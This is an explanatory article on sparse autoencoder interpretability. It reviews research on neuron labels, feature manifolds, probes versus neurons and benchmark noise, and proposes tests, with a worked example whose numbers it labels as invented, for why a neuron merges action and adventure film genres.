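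The "b" neuron does not exactly match the set of words that begin with "b", even though that set is clearly defined. A mismatch between a neuron and its label is therefore not evidence that the label is vague. A better label was also hard to find. A rule that the researchers fitted to the "b" neuron scored 0.93 on held-out examples but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. New words may help describe some neurons, but others may have no concise description, whatever words are used.

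### No single correct dictionary

If the neurons represented the right concepts and people described them with the wrong words, one might expect autoencoders of different sizes to converge on the same concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 neurons. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and contains no unit that splits into smaller ones.

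To find out what a smaller autoencoder had missed, they inserted neurons from a larger one into it. They took a better reconstruction as a sign that the new neuron had added information, and a worse one as a sign that it repeated what other neurons already did. Neurons that resembled none in the smaller autoencoder (a decoder cosine similarity below 0.7) usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 neurons in one autoencoder, 657 resembled none in the autoencoder half its size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

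The larger autoencoders were more complete, but many of their neurons could be broken down into simpler parts. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one, which described each neuron as a sum of about four such parts. The parts of a neuron for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a neuron's parts and asked it to pick the right neuron out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

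Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives the correct units and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They studied only two language models and did not include the largest autoencoders. Even so, the result complicates both sides of the argument about vocabulary. If an autoencoder with 22 neurons combines action and adventure while a larger one separates them, neither result identifies the true concepts of film or shows that the human genres are wrong.

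The absence of a single correct dictionary does not mean that the concepts are vague. The concept "Einstein", for example, has no borderline cases but still splits into parts.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts, such as temperature, colour or the year a film came out, vary by degrees. A model may arrange their values along a curve or surface in its embedding, which researchers call a feature manifold. Autoencoder neurons add straight directions, so they have to cover the curve piece by piece, and the boundaries between pieces need not correspond to anything in the concept.

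The simplest curve to study is a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 neurons trained on points from one circle. Each autoencoder divided the circle into different arcs, and smaller arcs slightly lowered the loss. The activity penalty explains why. Suppose the circle has radius 1, n directions are evenly spaced around it, and each point is an exact sum of the two nearest ones. The average total activity is then

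(n/π) · tan(π/n),

which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. (With more than four, a ReLU encoder can only approximate this.) The penalty keeps rewarding extra neurons, but by less and less. If the points are spread evenly, turning all the directions by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so only chance decides where the arcs begin.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They wrote sets of sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the day or the temperature. In the model's internal vectors, the days of the week formed a ring, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface. When the researchers moved a vector gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses this arrangement.

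They then trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The autoencoders had 8 or 16 times as many neurons as the vectors have numbers, with 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. The researchers analysed only those that captured more than 85% of the variance. For each curve or surface, they added neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that improved its reconstruction most. Ideally, a few neurons that all fire together would be enough, such as two for a ring in a plane, but the reconstruction kept improving well beyond that number.

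Bhalla and colleagues call this result "dilution", meaning that many neurons cover overlapping and partly redundant pieces of the same shape. Among the neurons that responded to years, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one temperature neuron labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another whose label concerns extreme heat. Both labels could be accurate, but they don't make it obvious that the neurons belong to one scale.

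In artificial data, the number of neurons active at a time strongly affected how well small groups of neurons captured whole shapes. The researchers placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 512 neurons. The groups did best when about four neurons were active at a time. Unrelated groups covered different parts of a shape when fewer neurons were active, and many redundant neurons fired on each point when more were active.

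Film embeddings may contain similar scales. The neuron that Klenitskiy and colleagues found for films from around 2004 and 2005 looks like a short piece of a curve for release dates. Action and adventure could also be regions of a continuous scale, from films that are nearly all combat to films that are nearly all journey. A neuron that covered the middle of that scale would fire for both genres. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equally good ways of dividing a manifold could explain why training runs differ.

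A long scale can also use up neurons that other concepts need. In one simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an autoencoder with 100 million neurons captured only 3 million features because a single common manifold used most of the neurons. The paper leaves open whether this happens in real models. When the points on a toy manifold also varied in their distance from the origin, the autoencoders did not keep dividing it into smaller pieces. If film vectors vary in length with popularity, as the word embeddings in Laurent and colleagues' experiment did with frequency, they may be closer to this harmless case. An autoencoder with only 22 neurons also has few to spare for dividing up scales.

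### What vagueness predicts

If the vagueness of the genre explains a neuron's poor performance, the neuron should fire strongly on films that everyone puts in the genre, at intermediate strength only on films people disagree about, and not at all on films that nobody puts there. Without a prediction about which films the neuron handles poorly, vagueness could explain any poor neuron after the fact.

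A neuron that merges two clear concepts, by contrast, would fire strongly both on films that everyone calls action and nobody calls adventure and on films for which the reverse is true. Neither group is borderline, so vagueness cannot explain the response. An autoencoder that is bad at detecting adventure would miss clear cases about as often as doubtful ones.

Intermediate activation alone would not establish vagueness, because activation may also depend on how typical or popular a film is. Comparing activation with viewers' disagreement would therefore require films of similar popularity and separate ratings of how typical each film is. It would also require enough viewers. With 50 answers per film, the standard error for a film that divides opinion evenly would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from a film that 80% of people put in the genre.

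## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Any of the four explanations could account for a neuron that fires on both action and adventure films, and examining the neuron more closely will not show which is right. A more useful test is whether the embedding encodes the difference between the genres. If it does, the autoencoder has failed to isolate that difference. Otherwise, researchers can try to restore it with a wider embedding or other viewing records, and check whether people agree on the genres.

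### Choosing the films

Films with both labels can't show whether the embedding separates the genres, so a test has to compare films with only one of the labels. But 16 of the 20 adventure-only films counted earlier in part of the MovieLens 1M list are children's films. A classifier that recognised only children's films would find most of these adventure-only films, even if the embedding contained nothing else about adventure.

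Excluding children's films removes this shortcut but leaves only four adventure films, or about 30 in the whole dataset if the rest of the list is similar. With 30 films, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A convincing test of this pair therefore needs a larger catalogue.

### Comparing probes with neurons

The simplest test of whether an embedding contains a distinction is a linear probe. For a film with embedding x, it computes

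p = σ(w·x + b)

and learns w and b from labelled films. Apart from σ, this is the score of a ReLU neuron. A linear probe therefore estimates how well the best possible ReLU neuron could do, and the best actual neuron shows how close the autoencoder came.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Boltz-1, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The concepts included local shapes of the protein chain, such as helices and strands. The best of 2,048 neurons reached an F1 of 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands, compared with 0.85 and 0.82 for linear probes on the original vectors. A probe on all the neurons' activations together recovered about 97% of the original probes' F1, so the autoencoder had kept the information about shape but spread it over several neurons.

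For film embeddings, a probe on all the neurons is less informative. If all 22 neurons fired on a film, their activations would normally determine its 20 original numbers, so the probe could recover any distinction those numbers contain, whatever the individual neurons stood for. A probe on the best two or three neurons is a better intermediate step. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose neurons by how much their average activation differed between two classes, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128, but even 16 would be most of a 22-neuron dictionary.

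A cluster can take several neurons to match because of the autoencoder rather than the embedding. The data of Zhang and colleagues include an edge cluster that a single neuron matched perfectly at one sparsity setting. At another setting, the best neuron for that cluster had an F1 of only 0.475, and three neurons together reached 0.996. The data were the same, so the difference came from the autoencoder.

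A gap between probes and neurons is common. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* gives an example from physics, with embeddings of 256 numbers. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single neuron passed validation for this task. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

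The gap appears even when researchers know the true concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, each artificial embedding is a sum of some of 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.974, so the embeddings clearly contained those features. The neurons of the best autoencoder averaged about 0.88. The autoencoders had only 4,096 neurons for 16,384 features, which probably explains part of the gap.

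Some gap between the best neuron and the probe is normal, so it helps to measure the gap for horror too. If horror's best neuron performs nearly as well as its probe but adventure's does not, the autoencoder handles adventure particularly poorly.

### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can fail although the embedding contains the distinction, as in the earlier example of three clusters on a line. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why this is likely when there are more concepts than dimensions. If at most k of n concepts are present at a time, the number of dimensions needed to recover them grows roughly as follows:

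- with a suitable nonlinear method: k·log(n/k)
- with a linear method: (k²/log k)·log(n/k)

For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for a nonlinear probe and 20,000 for a linear one. If viewing depended on 60 features, with five present in each film, they would give 12 and 39. An embedding of 20 numbers could then contain features that only the nonlinear probe can read. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide for small embeddings.

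If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the data contain the distinction, so the genres are not too vague to tell apart. The embedding may still be too narrow to arrange the genres so that a ReLU neuron can isolate them, or a different type of autoencoder might isolate them without changing the embedding. Further tests are needed to distinguish these possibilities.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide a useful set of nonlinear probes, including nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. For each of 113 classification tasks, they chose the best method on validation data and reported its result on separate test data. When they added probes on autoencoder neurons to the options, these scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, and the average test result became slightly worse. They also found no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, when one class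 was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. A probe on neurons is therefore unlikely to detect a rare genre that ordinary probes miss.

### How probes can mislead

Probes overfit when there are few films. With d numbers per film, a linear probe can perfectly fit half of all the ways to divide 2(d + 1) films into two groups, provided the films are not specially arranged. For d = 20, that is 42 films. A perfect result on 42 training films is therefore little evidence that the embedding contains the genres, and the probe needs to be tested on films it was not trained on. If a recommender produces a new vector at every step of a viewing history, all the vectors of one film must be in the same set, either training or test, or the probe can succeed by recognising the film.

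Choosing the best neuron is also a form of training. If there are ten test films from each of two genres, a neuron that fires at random on half of all films has a 2% chance of classifying at least 15 of the 20 correctly. Among 22 such neurons, there is a 37% chance that at least one does so, and among 2,048, about 42 would on average. Jedryszek and colleagues warn that such selection can inflate scores for rare concepts. Choosing the neuron on one set of films and scoring it on another avoids this problem.

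Missing labels affect probes as well. Jedryszek and colleagues' probe for helices had an F1 of 0.85 with complete labels, but only 0.41 with a database that labels only some regions of each protein. About 90% of its apparent false positives were helices. So if a probe for adventure fails, researchers should check the films it apparently misclassified before attributing the failure to the embedding.

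A probe may also find information the model doesn't use. Jedryszek and colleagues added each probe's direction to Boltz-1's internal vectors. The helix and coil directions raised the share of those shapes in the predicted proteins by about 0.04 and 0.06. The strand direction, whose probe had an F1 of 0.78 on the same proteins, never raised the share of strands by more than 0.003 at the same strength. The researchers suspect the model handles strands through a separate set of vectors that describe pairs of positions.

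Matrix factorization allows a simpler check. Moving a film's vector by w changes a user's score for the film by u·w. If this number is close to zero for every user, the recommender does not use the difference that the probe detects. If it is large but similar for everyone, the difference affects the film's overall popularity but not who will like it. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild the vectors may represent the difference in either case. The autoencoders of Arviv and colleagues are probably less likely to, because their loss also depends on the recommender's predictions.

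### Changing the autoencoder alone

If a probe succeeds and the neurons do not, the next step is to keep the embedding fixed and vary the number of neurons, L0, the type of autoencoder and the random seed. The hedging degree is a related check that measures how existing neurons change when the dictionary grows.

**Number of neurons.** *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b with about 16,000 and 65,000 neurons and similar L0 (116 and 93). It listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each class in a dataset and measured how many appeared on every list. When the classes were four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the model's own units and 18% for the smaller autoencoder. The larger autoencoder had less overlap on all five datasets, but some neurons were still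 shared.

A shared neuron may still distinguish the concepts by how strongly it fires. Fereidouni and colleagues measure this with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two concepts with activation distributions f₁ and f₂, it is

√(H((f₁ + f₂)/2) − (H(f₁) + H(f₂))/2),

where H is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a neuron fires weakly on 80% of action films and strongly on the rest, and the reverse is true for adventure films. The score is then 0.53. For four categories of news, the average score was 0.65 with the smaller autoencoder and 0.71 with the larger one. However, a neuron automatically scores 1 if it fires for only one category. Larger dictionaries tend to have more neurons that rarely fire, which could account for some of the increase.

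**Number of active neurons.** Zhang and colleagues also trained autoencoders on overlapping clusters in two dimensions. For each cluster, they found the neurons that fire on every one of its points, then the region where those neurons all fire. When about two neurons were active at a time, 59% of clusters with ReLU and 76% with Top-K shared their region with another cluster. With about 64 active, roughly three quarters of clusters had a region that contained no other whole cluster. The embedding had two dimensions throughout, so a low L0 (few active neurons) was enough to make the autoencoder merge clusters it could otherwise distinguish.

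In *SynthSAEBench*, as L0 rose from 15 to 45, neurons fired on more of the inputs that contained their feature, but also on more inputs that did not. A film study should report precision and recall separately, because an adventure neuron can fire on more adventure films just by firing on more films of every kind, which is not an improvement.

**Type of autoencoder.** *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested different types of autoencoder on artificial embeddings of 100 numbers, about as narrow as the music embeddings of Arviv and colleagues. Each embedding combined about 20 of 3,200 equally common features, and the autoencoders had the correct number of neurons and the correct L0. Top-K recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active neurons across a batch instead of the number for each input, recovered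 three features. Two other types did little better, though all three unsuccessful types explained about 67% of the variance.

When some features were much more common than others, Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. This matters for films because a researcher who had tried only BatchTopK on the equally common features might have concluded that 100 dimensions were too few.

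The best type of sparse autoencoder also depends on how the concepts lie in the embedding. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues trained several types on two-dimensional clusters. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, ReLU neurons never exceeded an F1 of about 0.5. SpaDE, in which a neuron's activity depends on the input's distance from a learned point, reached 1.0. In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. Top-K captured more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when it allowed at least about as many active neurons as the cluster had dimensions.

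Hindupur and colleagues conclude that changing the type of autoencoder can reveal some concepts and hide others. But their clusters were mutually exclusive, and many films are both action and adventure. SpaDE can also divide one concept among several neurons, so if it succeeds, it might do so by replacing a shared neuron with several very narrow ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues test whether the fault lies in the autoencoder's encoder or its decoder. They keep the decoder directions but replace the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse activations for each input. In their artificial data, the search did not help much with learned directions but worked almost perfectly with the true ones, so they conclude that the fault lies in how the autoencoder learns its directions. The same test would take little computation on a few thousand films. If the search separates the genres,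 the encoder was at fault; otherwise, the decoder directions are probably wrong.

Every setting needs runs with several random seeds, since two runs may represent the concept of adventure with different neurons. It also helps to compare the learned directions with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of some autoencoders at random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. On real language-model vectors, these autoencoders scored 0.69 on a test of how well a few neurons identify known concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a good score on such a test is not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions.

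### Can the measurements be trusted?

Small differences between autoencoders often reflect noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for language-model autoencoders. Chanin repeated each measure five times on the same autoencoder and calculated the standard deviation, s. Two single measurements must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.035 for a test of single neurons on five datasets, and 0.004 for a version with 113 datasets based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. A test on one pair of genres is likely to be noisier than either.

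Two of the measures failed more seriously. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the neurons most important for one class and checks whether probes for related classes still work. With 500 neurons switched off, scores fell as the autoencoders trained, even though the test looks well suited to related classes such as action and adventure. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off neurons can remove an unwanted association from a probe. On *SynthSAEBench* data, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

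Probes on a few neurons did best, but probes on 16 neurons were over 99% accurate for almost every autoencoder, including some that had recovered the true directions poorly. Probing only one or two neurons is therefore a more demanding test. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka autoencoders with three training seeds each, and on several measures a different autoencoder scored best for every seed.

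Even a precise measure may measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied when one neuron for a family of concepts, such as fruit, is cheaper than separate neurons for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that k members of the family are present at once, that each adds a common direction plus a part of its own with length α, and that every active neuron costs λ. Separate neurons reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of λk. A single family neuron costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The family neuron is cheaper if

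λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For an action-adventure film, k is 2, so the threshold is 2α². The more similar the two genres are, the more easily one neuron replaces two.

The researchers tested this idea on the language model Pythia-160M. They announced in advance that their measure of sharing should have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated threshold, but the correlation was +0.41. The measure was the share of a family's words that had the same strongest neuron, which is always at least 1/K in a family of K words (25% for four words, 10% for ten). The estimated threshold used K in place of k, so it also tended to be higher for small families. Family size therefore raised the correlation regardless of how the neurons behaved.

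Zhang, Yuan and colleagues discuss whether the measure or the theory had failed, but the evidence did not fully settle the question. They then developed another measure, based on decoder directions, and fixed its definition before testing it on new families. The correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, where they found the family's direction by a different method. Random groups of words did not reproduce this result. The result supports the new measure, but the original prediction still failed.

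Film studies have a similar problem, because purity depends on genre size. Researchers could avoid much of it by choosing the measure and the passing score in advance, then running the same test on random groups of films of the same size.

### Retraining the recommender

If linear and nonlinear probes both fail, changing the autoencoder cannot help. The next test is to retrain the recommender on the same records with a larger embedding dimension d, for example 40, 80 and 160 instead of 20. If a probe then separates the genres, the original embedding was probably too narrow. If probes still fail at every width, the records are the more likely cause.

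However, a larger d changes more than capacity. The penalty on large numbers may need a new weight, and wider recommenders tend to favour popular films less. A probe also overfits more easily. At d = 160, it can perfectly fit half of all possible ways to divide 322 films into two groups, compared with 42 films at d = 20. Even *SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial embeddings, changed the amount of training data along with the width. Its autoencoders received about three times as much data at a width of 1,536 as at 256, to allow for their greater size.

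That experiment also shows why reconstruction is a poor guide to how well neurons match the true features. Narrower embeddings made the features overlap more, and most autoencoders then explained less variance. One type, Matching Pursuit, explained more because it used the accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction, but its neurons matched the true features less well.

To help isolate the effect of capacity in matrix factorization, researchers can train a recommender with 160-dimensional embeddings, keep only the 20 directions that contribute most to its predicted scores, and run the probe again. If the probe works with all 160 directions but fails with those 20, the difference between the genres was too weak to be represented in a narrow embedding. If it also works with the 20, something other than the added dimensions must have improved the recommender.

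The next experiment keeps d at 20 and changes the viewing records. Researchers can give more weight to users who strongly prefer one genre. They can also add artificial users who watch only action or only adventure, and increase their number until the probe succeeds. If only a few are needed, that would suggest the recommender can easily learn the distinction when the records contain it.

Even if altering the records lets the embedding separate the genres, the original records may still have contained the difference between them. Suppose that difference is the 31st strongest pattern in viewing. An embedding with 20 dimensions loses it, while one with 40 keeps it. Strengthening the pattern until it ranks 12th would also restore it at 20 dimensions. Since either change can restore the difference, only the test with a larger d on unchanged records shows whether those records already contained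 it.

A probe can also use the viewing records directly. Each film then has 6,040 inputs, one per user, showing whether that user watched it. If the probe predicts the genres of films held out of training, the records contain the distinction. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because a few hundred films are far too few to train a probe with that many inputs.

### Asking people

Once several people have classified the same films, researchers can run the probe separately on the films they agree on and the films they don't. If vagueness is the main problem, the probe and the best neuron should both do well on the undisputed films, and the neuron's activation should be intermediate on the disputed ones.

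This test also has a weakness, because films that everyone agrees about are usually typical examples, and almost any classifier does better on those. An improvement on undisputed adventure films is stronger evidence if it exceeds the improvement on undisputed horror films.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that only one explanation is true.

| Test | Embedding too narrow | Autoencoder at fault | Records do not separate the genres | Genres vague |
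|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | does poorly | succeeds | fails | succeeds on undisputed films |
| Nonlinear probe | may succeed | succeeds | fails | succeeds on undisputed films |
| Different m, L0, type or seed | little gain, though another type may help | best neuron approaches the probe | no gain | no gain on disputed films |
| Larger d, same records | probe succeeds | probe changes little | probe still fails | no gain on disputed films |
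| Same d, altered records | probe may succeed | probe changes little | probe succeeds | no gain on disputed films |
| Several people classify the films | they mostly agree | they mostly agree | they mostly agree | they often disagree |
| Activation on disputed films | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | intermediate |

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a large catalogue has 400 films that are either action or adventure, none of them children's films. One person has assigned 200 to each genre. The embedding has 20 numbers and the autoencoder has 22 neurons. Each score is the share of unseen films that the probe or neuron classifies correctly, with a margin of error of up to 0.05. Guessing gives 0.50. The columns show what researchers might find in four situations.

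| Test | Autoencoder at fault | Embedding too narrow | Records do not separate the genres | Genres vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, d = 20 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Nonlinear probe, d = 20 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Best neuron, m = 22 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Best neuron, m = 200 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Linear probe, d = 100 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe, d = 20, altered records | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
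| Films on which two people agree | 96% | 96% | 96% | 80% |

When the autoencoder is the problem, the probe scores well from the start and only the neuron scores poorly. Adding neurons closes most of the gap, so the recommender does not need retraining. When the embedding is too narrow, extra neurons do not help, but a wider embedding raises the probe's score from 0.57 to 0.89. Altering the records also helps in this case. When the records do not separate the genres, altering the records is the only change that helps.

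In the vague case, by contrast, the probe does fairly well but stops improving. Suppose everyone agrees about 60% of the films and opinion divides evenly on the other 40%. Two people then agree on 80% of films, and no probe can be expected to score above 0.80. The probe's 0.78 is close to this limit. If it scores 0.97 on the undisputed films and 0.50 on the others, its overall score is 0.78, as in the table. The neuron might have an average activation of 0.8 on undisputed adventure films, 0.4 on disputed films and close to zero on undisputed action films.

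Now suppose that the embedding is too narrow and the autoencoder also has too few neurons. A linear probe scores 0.66 at d = 20 and 0.90 at d = 100. The best neuron has these scores:

| | 22 neurons | 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| d = 20 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| d = 100 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

In the original model, adding neurons alone raises the score by 0.08, and widening the embedding alone raises it by 0.03. Making both changes raises it by 0.30. A researcher who tried each change only separately might reject both explanations, although both are correct. Widening the embedding alone helps so little partly because it worsens the shortage of neurons, reducing the autoencoder from 1.1 neurons per dimension to 0.22.

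At d = 20, the larger autoencoder's best neuron almost matches the probe (0.65 versus 0.66), so the embedding is now the limit. At d = 100, the smaller autoencoder's best neuron is far below the probe (0.60 versus 0.90), so the autoencoder is the limit. With both the larger embedding and the larger autoencoder, the best neuron still misclassifies 52 of the 400 films. The researchers could ask several people to classify those 52, along with a random sample of the others. If people disagree much more often about the 52, vagueness is a third cause.
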